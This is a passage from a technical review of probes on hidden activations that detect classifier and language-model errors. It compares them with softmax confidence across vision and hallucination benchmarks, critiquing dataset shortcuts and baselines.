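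They arranged each probe's ten numbers in the order that the network's output ranked the classes, so the first number always belonged to the predicted class. This lets the second classifier check whether the earlier layers' probes match the prediction. If the network predicts "cat" but the probes at several earlier layers score "dog" highest, the prediction is more suspect than if every probe scores "cat" highest.

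The detector and the network learned from separate images:

| Images | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, first part | 30,000 | Train the network |
| Training set, second part | 10,000 | Fit the probes and the second classifier |
| Training set, third part | 10,000 | Choose settings |
| Test set | 10,000 | Calculate AUROC |

The network's accuracy was 90.4% with fewer training images, compared with 92.5% with the usual 50,000. Chen and colleagues also trained baselines on the network's ten output probabilities, using the same 10,000 images. For both kinds of input, they tried logistic regression and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

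They then repeated the experiment after replacing a random 30% of the training labels with wrong ones, which lowered the network's accuracy to 77.4%. The test labels stayed correct. They also ran a test that mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with those of CIFAR-100. The two datasets share no classes, so every answer to a CIFAR-100 image was wrong. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

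| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean labels | CIFAR-10, 30% noise | With CIFAR-100, clean labels | With CIFAR-100, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Output only, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Output only, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probes, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

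With clean labels, no detector beat maximum softmax probability (MSP). The boosted trees relied mostly on the final scores of the two most likely classes, so they had roughly relearned the margin between those two scores.

Logistic regression on the probes did worse than MSP, which is odd because its inputs included the network's output, and it could have given every other input a weight of zero. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty that favors zero weights but found no satisfactory explanation for the result. One possible cause is that they fitted the probes and the logistic regression on the same 10,000 images. The probes would have been more accurate on those images than on new ones, so the logistic regression may have given them too much weight.

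### Why label noise opens the gap

With noisy labels, the best probe-based detector beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 0.14. The best baseline fitted to the model's outputs achieved 0.06 of this gain, so that part required only labelled examples of right and wrong answers, without access to the hidden layers. The hidden layers added the other 0.08. Temperature scaling made almost no difference in either condition.

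Random label noise doesn't have to spoil a ranking. Suppose an image belongs to class *k* with probability *q*. After the replacement, its recorded label is *k* with probability

0.7*q* + (0.3/9)(1 − *q*) ≈ 0.03 + 0.67*q*,

which still rises with *q*. A network that learned these frequencies exactly would be less confident but would rank its answers in the same order. AUROCs from two different networks are hard to compare, but a fall from 0.91 to 0.74 suggests that this network learned something else, perhaps by memorising individual wrong labels.

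The formula also shows why the second classifier could learn from noisy labels. That classifier learned to predict whether the network's answer matched the recorded label, and the chance of a match still rises with the chance that the answer is right.

When the network had been trained on noisy labels, the boosted trees made little use of its output and relied mainly on the level just before it, along with earlier levels as far back as the twelfth. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong labels affect the output most directly and leave earlier features more intact. Another possible explanation is that the probes had 10,000 images that the network had never trained on, so they could learn to classify anew from features that were still good. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

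Both explanations are consistent with the link that Gollakota and colleagues proved between loss prediction and miscalibration, though here the researchers created the flaw deliberately. Refitting the network's last layer on clean data might be a better remedy than adding a detector.

The tests with CIFAR-100 show a similar gap, although the detectors were not trained on CIFAR-100 images. Chen and colleagues set each noisy-label detector to accept 70% of the right answers. On CIFAR-10 alone, 95% of the answers accepted by the probe-based detector were right, compared with 87% for MSP. When they added the CIFAR-100 images, these figures fell to 71% and 54%. Some decline was inevitable because all 10,000 added images counted as wrong answers. Judging by these figures, the probe-based detector accepted roughly a fifth of the CIFAR-100 images and MSP nearly two fifths.

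Chen and colleagues compare the noise condition to crowd-sourced labelling, but it is only partly realistic. The experiment chose wrong labels at random, whereas annotators tend to confuse similar classes. In the clean condition, which is closer to the usual benchmark setting, the hidden layers added no measurable improvement.

### One detector for several kinds of failure

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, used the same kind of detector for ordinary mistakes, corrupted images, unfamiliar images and adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. They joined the last hidden layer's activations to the sorted softmax probabilities (largest first), which gave 2,048 + 10 = 2,058 numbers per image for their CIFAR-10 network. They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that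 separates two classes by the widest margin, and scored each input by its position relative to that boundary.

The table shows the AUROC for separating each kind of failure from correctly classified images, using five-fold cross-validation.

| Network's training data | Failures to detect | MSP | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary mistakes | 0.930 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 0.925 | 0.970 |
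| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | 0.945 | 0.982 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary mistakes | 0.860 | 0.847 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs of places | 0.882 | 0.992 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted images | 0.895 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary mistakes | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of places | 0.846 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet | Corrupted images | 0.927 | 1.000 |

The paper's results table appears to swap the AUROC and AUPR headings for the SVM on ImageNet. It lists 0.941 for all failures combined as AUPR, while the abstract and discussion give that number as the AUROC. The values above follow the abstract. If the table's headings are right, the SVM's AUROC for ordinary ImageNet mistakes is 0.868, which is still above MSP's.

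The abstract's other headline figures, 0.973 for CIFAR-10 and 0.957 for Tiny ImageNet, come from networks trained with Outlier Exposure, which uses unrelated images to train the network to be unsure about them. With ordinary frozen networks, the SVM's AUROCs for all failures combined were 0.969 on CIFAR-10 and 0.931 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.925 and 0.886 for MSP.

The SVM detected ordinary mistakes slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and worse on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 475 test images. With 475 errors and as many correct answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.93 is about 0.009, the same size as the SVM's gain. So few errors also give an SVM with 2,058 inputs little training data. ImageNet had thousands of errors, which may be why the gain was larger there.

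### How fair was the comparison?

The large gains on altered and unfamiliar images are harder to interpret. In each row of the table, the SVM was trained on examples of the same kind of failure it was tested on, while MSP had no training. In the rows for photographs of places, the SVM only had to distinguish two collections of photographs, which differ in many ways besides whether the network classifies them correctly.

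The SVM's inputs also included the softmax probabilities, and the comparison had no SVM trained on those probabilities alone. Its gains could therefore come from the labels, the smaller softmax probabilities or the activations. Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had included a baseline trained only on softmax probabilities, and it accounted for almost half of the gain in their noisy condition. Gorbett and Blanchard also balanced the classes, which inflates AUPR because the CIFAR-10 network's real error rate is under 5%.

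Gorbett and Blanchard addressed the first problem by training the SVM on three of four failure types and testing it on the fourth. The MSP scores for the same types come from their main comparison.

| Type missing from training | SVM | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.863 | 0.930 |
| Adversarial images | 0.822 | 0.830 |
| House numbers | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Corrupted images | 0.952 | 0.945 |

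When its training data included no examples of the failure type being tested, the SVM was clearly better than MSP only on house numbers. Its AUROC on adversarial images fell from 0.999 to 0.822 when such images were left out of training. When trained only on other failures, it was much worse than MSP at ranking ordinary mistakes, even though its inputs included the softmax probabilities.

Another of their experiments may explain this. Linear SVMs told the failure types apart with AUROCs between 0.935 and 1.000, while MSP scored between 0.52 and 0.68. Each type seems to have its own pattern in the activations, so a detector trained on some types may recognise their patterns without learning a general sign of error. The attacks were also made without knowledge of the detector, so detecting them doesn't show that it is robust to an attacker who knows about it.

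Gorbett and Blanchard also tested images for which the CIFAR-10 network's top probability exceeded 0.99999. On these, MSP had an AUROC of 0.513 and the SVM had 0.922. The activations clearly contained information that MSP had lost, but the test puts MSP at a large disadvantage because it selects images by the same number that MSP uses to rank them. There may also have been many ties, since a standard 32-bit number can take only about 170 different values between 0.99999 and 1. The gap between the top two logits would have been a stronger baseline, because it can still vary widely among images whose top probabilities are almost identical. The failures also included corrupted, unfamiliar and adversarial images, so the 0.922 may not apply to confident mistakes on ordinary photographs.

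The researchers' best evidence that the SVM detects more than image damage is that it separated correctly classified corrupted images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.956. MSP had AUROCs of about 0.8 when separating correctly classified corrupted images from other failures. Leakage could explain part of the SVM's success, because the corrupted collection has 75 versions of each photograph, and versions of the same photograph may have been in both the training and test folds.

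### Learned predictors for newer vision models

Researchers have since trained error and loss predictors on much larger vision models. These predictors are usually small neural networks instead of linear probes, but most still use frozen features. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024) describes one that predicts the loss of a large vision transformer. Computing the features once and storing them reduced the training time for 92 million samples from 18 days to under two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

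*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) reports state-of-the-art results for a predictor of this kind on datasets it had not trained on. The predictor is trained to rank losses correctly, which keeps its scores consistent between tasks whose losses have different scales, according to *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025).

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tested learned predictors on CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the candidate class name whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. A softmax over the similarities gives probabilities, so MSP can be computed as usual. Without training on the datasets' own labels, CLIP averaged 62.7% accuracy over 13 datasets. That leaves a predictor plenty of errors to learn from, unlike the 2020 predictor, which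 was trained on 475 mistakes.

The table shows AUROC for error detection with different inputs to the predictor. In the last row, CLIP had to match web images to their captions in batches of 1,024.

| Dataset | MSP | Image vector | Image vector and predicted class | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.888 | 0.895 |
| Web captions | 0.888 | 0.740 | 0.889 | 0.952 |

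A predictor that received only the image vector did well with ten classes but fell below maximum softmax probability on the other two tasks. The problem is clearest with captions. The same image can be easy to match in one batch and hard in another that contains a similar caption, but this predictor gives it the same score both times. Adding the vector of the chosen caption helped, and the full method also added a weighted summary of all the candidates.

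On ImageNet the list of classes is fixed, so the image vector already determines which class CLIP will choose. Supplying the predicted class therefore adds no information, but it raised the AUROC by 0.10 because the predictor no longer had to work out the class from 1,000 similarities. A linear probe also could not compute the similarities themselves, because each is a product of two vectors and not a linear function of their entries. Lafon and colleagues used a non-linear network for this reason.

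MSP was not trained in this comparison either. The closest baseline to a classifier trained on the outputs was Rel-U, an earlier method that learns from the model's outputs how classes relate to one another. Its average AUROC was 0.807, slightly below MSP's 0.818, so this kind of training on outputs did not help. A simple classifier trained on all the similarities might have done better. ImageNet has more classes than the image vector has dimensions, so the full set of similarities holds nearly everything in the vector. The new method's advantage on ImageNet is therefore over a single number taken from the output, and it could be much smaller over a classifier that uses the whole output.

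Lafon and colleagues also compared training targets on ImageNet. A detector trained to predict whether CLIP was wrong reached an AUROC of 0.886, while one trained with squared error to predict CLIP's loss reached 0.848. Giving errors more weight when they were rare raised the first score to 0.895. These results favor training error detectors directly on the error label.

These gains depended on training with labels from the dataset being tested. Lafon and colleagues also trained their detector on web captions and tested it on 12 other datasets. At the threshold that accepted 95% of right answers, it accepted 68.6% of errors on average, compared with 70.5% for MSP. MSP did better on four of the 12 datasets in their table, although they report that the detector beat it on every one. The predictor that used only the image vector accepted 89.1% of errors.

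Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, also used one detector for several failure types, again with CLIP. They split CLIP's activations into 49,152 features, kept the 300 most active for each image and trained a five-layer network on them. Its AUROCs were 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet. It beat four other learned or concept-based detectors, but the comparison did not include MSP. As in the 2020 study, the training and test sets contained the same types of failure, so the scores may again depend partly on recognising those types.

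### What activations add to a strong softmax score

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, elaborate scores rarely outperformed maximum softmax probability (MSP) and similar baselines at detecting failures. Two other 2026 studies examined features from the last hidden layer as a supplement to MSP rather than a replacement.

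*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) starts from the observation that MSP is insensitive to most small changes in a network's last hidden activation. In one vision transformer, this activation has 768 dimensions, and for any given image, small changes along all but one direction have almost no effect on MSP.

Much of the information that seemed useful in the activations was already in the maximum softmax probability (MSP). When Shin and Kim used a distance score alone, comparing each image with its predicted class instead of with all the training images raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the score with MSP, the same change raised AUROC by only about 0.2 points. They therefore removed the 512 directions in which correctly classified images vary most, and measured each image's distance from its predicted class in the remaining directions. They combined this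 distance with MSP, using one weight tuned on ordinary validation images.

| Network | MSP | MSP and distance |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

These AUROCs are averages over 77 collections of corrupted or unusual images. The gains were generally larger for networks whose MSP was weaker on ordinary images. To check whether differences in network design explained this, Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same transformer that differed only in their final training. The version with the better MSP gained 0.08 percentage points, and the other gained 0.42.

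The combination matched or beat MSP's AUROC in 379 of 385 tests, and its largest loss was 0.0002. Shin and Kim did not train a probe on error labels, so a supervised detector might do better with the same features. Their distance measure also cannot flag an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

Adding a feature can also make a detector worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) fitted logistic regressions to detect the errors of a CIFAR-10 network that was 92.9% accurate. MSP alone had an AUROC of 0.9230, and MSP with entropy had 0.9235. Adding the distance from the average activation of the predicted class lowered the AUROC to 0.8814. With thresholds meant to keep errors below 5%, entropy alone accepted 84.8% of test images, and the score combining all three features accepted 80.6%.

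The logistic regression could have given the distance zero weight, but its training data contained only 76 errors, and minimising log loss on the training images does not guarantee a good ranking of new images. The study used one network and one training run. It also reduced each activation to a single distance, so a probe on the full activation could behave differently.

Probes have shown much larger gains on models with weak confidence scores. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) studied VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs and outputs a confidence score rather than class probabilities. VGGT still failed on 12.2% of the image pairs in the half where it was most confident. A probe on its features detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.699 for the confidence score, and the intervals around the two values did not overlap. A control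 using only image size and shape scored 0.498, about chance, so the probe was not relying on those. On a second model, π³, the confidence score had an AUROC of only 0.528 in the most confident half.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found similar differences in models that answer questions about pictures. On a difficult set of questions about which objects a picture contains, output confidence had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.55 on three models, while the best layer's probe had AUROCs between 0.738 and 0.971. On two sets of more varied questions, each method did better in three of the six comparisons.

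## Language models: predicting wrong answers and high-loss tokens

Probes on language models have beaten simple confidence scores by wide margins in some tests and lost to them in others. The result depends on who wrote the answers, how researchers graded them and which errors the detector had to rank. In several of the tests with the largest margins, the model did not answer the questions itself.

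### Grading free text

A language model asked for the capital of Australia can reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a paragraph that mentions both Canberra and Sydney. Researchers therefore have to grade the answers before they can train or test an error detector.

Exact matching is the strictest way to grade answers. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) counted a tool call as correct only if it was identical to the one in the dataset, which rejects a differently written call that would do the same thing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) graded short factual answers by looking for the reference answer or one of its listed aliases. Longer answers usually need to be graded by human annotators or a second language model.

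Answers labeled correct and incorrect often differ in length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers a language-model judge marked as wrong tended to be longer, and that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. Ready-made datasets can have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, each with one faithful answer and one hallucination (a fluent answer that is false or unsupported). The hallucinations averaged 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for the faithful answers. Whether an answer contained a number was much less informative, since 71.1% of hallucinations and 66.9% of faithful answers did.

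A detector that correlates with answer length may still measure something useful, since a model might write more when it lacks a fact. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checked this for a confidence score taken from the answer's first token. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 on three models, but shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right. On TriviaQA, another question set, correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 remained for two of the three models.

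### Doubt about facts and doubt about wording

A language model spreads its probability over wordings as well as facts, so the probability of its most likely reply can understate its confidence in the answer. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.45, "It's Canberra" 0.45 and "Sydney" 0.10 on one question, and "Paris" 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.40 on another. The model puts 0.90 of its probability on Canberra and only 0.60 on Paris, but the Canberra answer looks riskier if we compare only the most likely replies, at 0.45 and 0.60.

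Semantic entropy corrects for this by sampling several replies, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. With exact probabilities, the entropy would be 0.33 for the Canberra question and 0.67 for the Paris question, which ranks the two questions correctly. Like other sampling methods, semantic entropy is slow.

A remedy that takes less computation is to use only the tokens that carry the answer, such as those of "Canberra" in "The capital is Canberra". *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses the mean, highest and lowest softmax probability over such tokens as three baselines. Subramani and colleagues multiplied the token probabilities of each tool call but left out the formatting that appears in every call, because including it made the confidence less accurate.

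### Before, at and after the answer

A probe on the last prompt token uses only the prompt. If the model samples its answer, the same activation can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so the probe can at best estimate the question's error rate. Suppose half the questions have an error rate of 20% and the other half 60%. A probe that separated the two halves perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.71 for predicting whether a single answer is wrong. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes this limit because the prompt then determines the answer.

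*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains a probe to predict a model's error rate on each question directly. The training target is the share of wrong answers among several sampled answers. The probe uses an attention mechanism, so it is not linear. Its average AUROC was 0.79 on the SQuAD question set and 0.74 on Natural Questions. Probes trained to predict how much the answers differed in meaning reached at most 0.62 and 0.59.

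Once the model has written an answer, a probe can use activations that depend on that answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) compared linear probes at the last prompt token, at the end of the reply and at the exact answer tokens. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes detected errors best at the answer tokens. Using these tokens requires first finding the answer within the reply. The end of the reply is easier to find, but the activations there may also reflect the reply's length and style.

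A fair comparison applies the probe and softmax confidence at the same point in the answer. A probe applied to a finished reply has access to more information than the entropy at the first token does, so a higher AUROC for the probe would not show that activations are better than probabilities at detecting errors.

### The first comparisons

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) describes two early methods that many later studies use as baselines. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), which prompts a model to judge its own answer in another pass and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, a classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's hidden activations.

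*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) compared several kinds of internal information with the softmax output. Classifiers using attention scores or the activations of fully connected layers had AUROCs above 0.70 in most cases and generally did better than those using softmax. The softmax classifiers still beat chance on every task. A classifier trained on all of this information, plus a measure of each input token's influence, did no better than classifiers trained on one kind. This suggests that the activations and the output contain much of the same information about whether an answer is wrong.

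### Answers supplied by the benchmark

Aiersilan compared probes with sampling-based detectors and found some of the largest performance gaps between them in the literature. The study used up to 400 items from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate common human mistakes; HaluEval, which supplies a relevant passage with each question; FEVER, which contains claims to check against Wikipedia; and the set of invented statements. The table gives the range of AUROCs across three models, using the best layer for each probe.

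| Dataset | Linear probe | Sampling-based scores | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.425–0.527 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Invented statements | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.639–0.774 |

Unlike the probes, the sampling methods did not use the benchmark's answers, so they gave the true and false answers to a prompt the same score, apart from random variation. Their AUROCs were therefore bound to be near 0.5. The study had no token-probability baseline, such as the log-probability of the supplied answer, so it does not show whether probes beat output confidence.

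The attention results suggest that HaluEval's correct and wrong answers differ in surface features. Attention entropy measures how widely the last token spreads its attention over the earlier text. On HaluEval, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.941 in the network's first block, where the model has done very little processing. Aiersilan proposes that attention concentrates on the passage when the passage supports the answer. But attention can also spread more widely when there are more tokens, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that HaluEval's wrong answers tend to be longer. A classifier given only the answer's length would help separate these explanations.

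Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested the effect of dataset construction more directly. They report that HaluEval and three other datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. TXTEMB, a text comparison that uses no language model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. DRIFT, a logistic regression on the differences between activations at four upper layers, had an AUROC on HaluEval of 0.96 with supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

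The drop to 0.62 is good evidence that supplied answers make detection much easier. Part of the drop may instead occur because a model's own mistakes are answers it assigned enough probability to generate, and these may be harder to detect than another system's mistakes. The TXTEMB result is weaker evidence. Its published formula measures the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, so it gives the same score whichever of the two is being tested. If the researchers instead compared each answer with the reference, TXTEMB was given the correct answers. A classifier trained on the wording of the answers, with the same labels as the probe, would be a better control.

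The criticism also applies only partly to Aiersilan's study, which showed the model one answer at a time. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.54 on HaluEval with both answers in the prompt, while Aiersilan's similar probes had at least 0.997. The models differed too, but such a large gap suggests that results depend heavily on how the answers are presented. Dataset construction probably explains a good part of the 0.997, though neither study measures how much.

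### Probes against token probabilities

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also compared probes with output-based scores. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on TruthfulQA and on two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, whose answers they describe as freely generated. HaluBench covers several subjects, and an automated judge labeled its answers. Human annotators labeled the answers in RAGTruth, which are based on retrieved passages.

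| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

On HaluBench, both probes beat mean log-probability by 0.35 AUROC. Their lead falls to 0.15 when the baseline is a classifier trained on statistics such as the lowest log-probability and how log-probability changes over the answer. The probes performed similarly on other models, each with a mean AUROC of 0.88 across twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

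HaluBench may contain shortcuts of its own. TXTEMB has an AUROC of 0.77 on it in the paper's main results, but about 0.50 in a summary diagram. The dataset also has one fixed set of 500 labelled answers, so the twelve models probably processed stored text instead of answering the questions themselves. If so, a low log-probability could mean only that the model would have worded the answer differently.

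On RAGTruth, neither the probes nor the output scores were useful. The paper reports a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods, but its results table lists 0.78 for one that measures how activations vary across ten sampled answers. The probes may have failed because DRIFT averages activations over the whole answer, which could dilute the sign of an error when only one phrase in a long answer is wrong.

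Tool calls avoid some of these problems because the model writes the call and the call is simple to grade. Subramani and colleagues decoded a preliminary version of each call from every layer and measured how similar it was to the final version. A call that changes sharply in the last few layers may be less reliable than one that settles earlier. They trained a classifier on these similarities and the model's raw confidence, then tested it on 750 calls to 50 programs.

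The main measure was utility, which gives 1 point for running a correct call, 0 for declining and a penalty for running a wrong one. Averaged over a range of penalties, the classifier scored 0.144, 0.104 and 0.095 on three Llama models, compared with 0.118, 0.063 and 0.057 for the best recalibrated version of raw confidence. Using information from the layers therefore improved decisions about which calls to run. However, these figures are not AUROCs, and the classifier's features are similarities between texts, not the activations a linear probe would use.

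### When the model says "I don't know"

When a model declines to answer a question, researchers have to decide whether to count that as a failure. This decision can change which detector looks better, as Sadeghi and Becker found on 4,000 PopQA questions. They allowed three models to answer "I don't know", and the models did so on 57% to 78% of the questions and answered 11% to 21% correctly.

Each model gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers to every question. Sadeghi and Becker trained a linear probe on the last prompt token to predict whether none of the six would be correct. They compared it with the entropy of the first answer token, which needs no training. They also divided the wrong greedy answers into groups:

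- A reachable error is one where at least one of the five samples was correct.
- An uncertain error has no correct sample, and at most two samples repeat the wrong greedy answer.
- A confident error has no correct sample, and at least four samples repeat the wrong greedy answer.

The probe and the entropy each did better on some comparisons.

| What the detector had to separate | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3.5-9B |
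|---|---|---|
| Reachable errors from other errors | Probe ahead by 0.13 and 0.17 | No clear advantage for the probe |
| The same, with refusals included | Probe clearly ahead | Probe clearly ahead |
| Uncertain errors from confident errors | Entropy clearly ahead | Entropy ahead, but within the margin of error |
| All questions, by whether any answer was correct | Probe ahead by 0.15 and 0.11 | Tied at 0.88 |

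With refusals included, the probe's lead ranged from 0.09 to 0.37 across the three models. Refusals made up 68% to 92% of the responses that were not correct, so the probe had mostly learned to predict "I don't know". Entropy can miss these cases because a model may assign very high probability to a refusal. But a refusal is visible in the output, so a user who wants to catch wrong answers does not need a detector for it.

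Among wrong answers alone, the probe's AUROCs for reachable errors were only 0.61 to 0.64. The groups were small, with 71 reachable errors for Llama, 35 for Gemma and 33 for Qwen. Five samples also miss many reachable answers. If the model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, the probability that all five samples miss it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

Entropy separated uncertain from confident errors with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the probe. This comparison favors entropy because the groups depend on how often the model repeats its answer, and a model with low first-token entropy tends to repeat its answer. The probe's training labels were also the same for both groups, so it was not trained to separate them.

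Confident errors are the bigger problem for users because an output score tends to rank them as safe. The probe did little to distinguish them from uncertain errors. Neither comparison measures how well the two detectors separate wrong greedy answers from right ones, which is the usual error-detection task.

### Detecting a corrupted step without predicting failure

The arithmetic study in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* is the clearest case of a probe that detects a fault but does not predict its consequences. The researchers took 500 problems of two to four steps and introduced five kinds of mistake into them, such as adding 1, multiplying by 10 or using the wrong unit.

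The table compares the probes, which the researchers trained only to detect tampering, with the best of six output scores, including entropy, token probability and the margin between the top two tokens. The probes' AUROCs are for activations at the last token.

| Model | Probe, detecting tampering | Best output score, detecting tampering | Probe, predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
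| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

When the researchers left one kind of mistake out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91 on every model.

The gap between the probes and the output scores is little evidence about error detection. If an earlier step wrongly gives 13 and the next step is to add 5, then 18 is the correct sum, so there is no reason to expect the output scores to show uncertainty about the addition. The output scores were also not trained on tampered problems. One of them, peak entropy, had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on the models without extended reasoning for which the paper lists it. That suggests its values were tied, perhaps because the researchers recorded them incorrectly.

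The probes might fail to predict the final answer because every tampered problem had the same label in training, whether or not the model recovered. Training therefore did not reward a probe for ranking one tampered problem above another. A probe can detect tampering perfectly by giving all tampered problems high scores, yet rank them arbitrarily.

The paper's formula also counts a problem as a failure only if the model solved the original version and got the tampered version wrong. Problems that it got wrong both times count as non-failures. The models solved at most 31% of the original problems, so most of the non-failures had wrong final answers too. The near-chance AUROCs therefore show that the probes could not pick out the answers that tampering ruined, but they do not measure how well the probes would separate right answers from wrong ones.

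The study also had few failures to test on. It reports 258 responses per model, three for each of 86 problems, and a model that solved 31% of them could have at most 27 failures. With so few failures, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.07 or more. The results rule out a strong predictor of failure, but a weak one with an AUROC of 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Another experiment also suggests that detecting tampering is different from predicting errors. When a probe raised an alarm, the researchers had the model redo the previous step and replaced the wrong value with the result. The share of tampered problems that the probe flagged fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly, because the model often got the answer wrong for other reasons.

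A tampering probe could still help protect a system that passes results from one step to the next, but detecting a bad input is a different task from predicting an error.

### Next-token loss

Researchers can study next-token loss without a grader because the text supplies the correct token. A passage of 1,000 tokens gives nearly 1,000 labelled predictions. However, a high loss can reflect either the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or inherent unpredictability in the text (aleatoric uncertainty).

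If *q* is the true distribution of the next token and *p* is the model's output, the average log loss is

E[−ln *p*] = *H*(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

The entropy *H*(*q*) is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The invented examples below have only two possible next tokens.

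| Position in the text | Model's output | True frequencies | Output entropy | Average loss | Unavoidable part | Removable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good wordings | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A fact the model lacks | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two good wordings, with an overconfident model | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

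Output entropy correctly predicts the average loss for the two equally good wordings and for the missing fact. A loss probe could improve on entropy only where the model is overconfident. Neither entropy nor a perfect loss probe would distinguish these two cases, because the average loss is 0.69 in both. A user who wants to know when to look something up needs a probe trained to predict something other than loss.

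Ahdritz and colleagues trained small linear probes to predict whether a much larger model will be more confident about the next token. They report that the probes do this accurately, including on kinds of text absent from the probes' training data. They also developed a method that needs no labels from the larger model and performs better than chance.

Their results show that activations contain information about the source of a model's uncertainty that a single entropy value cannot express. They do not show that a probe ranks high-loss tokens better than entropy does, because a token can be unpredictable for both models and still have a high loss. Testing that would require training a probe on the loss and comparing it with entropy and a fitted output baseline on the same tokens.

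A detector of high-loss tokens can get a high AUROC just by separating tokens that are easy to predict, such as the last piece of a long word, from harder ones, such as the first word of a sentence. Comparing only tokens with similar output entropy would show whether the activations contain information about the loss that the output lacks.

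## What a probe adds once the output is fully used

A probe can beat entropy by a wide margin and still add little to a detector that makes full use of the output. Part of the probe's advantage may come from training on labelled errors. It may also rely on the question's difficulty or topic, or on the answer's wording, all of which a text classifier could use without access to activations.

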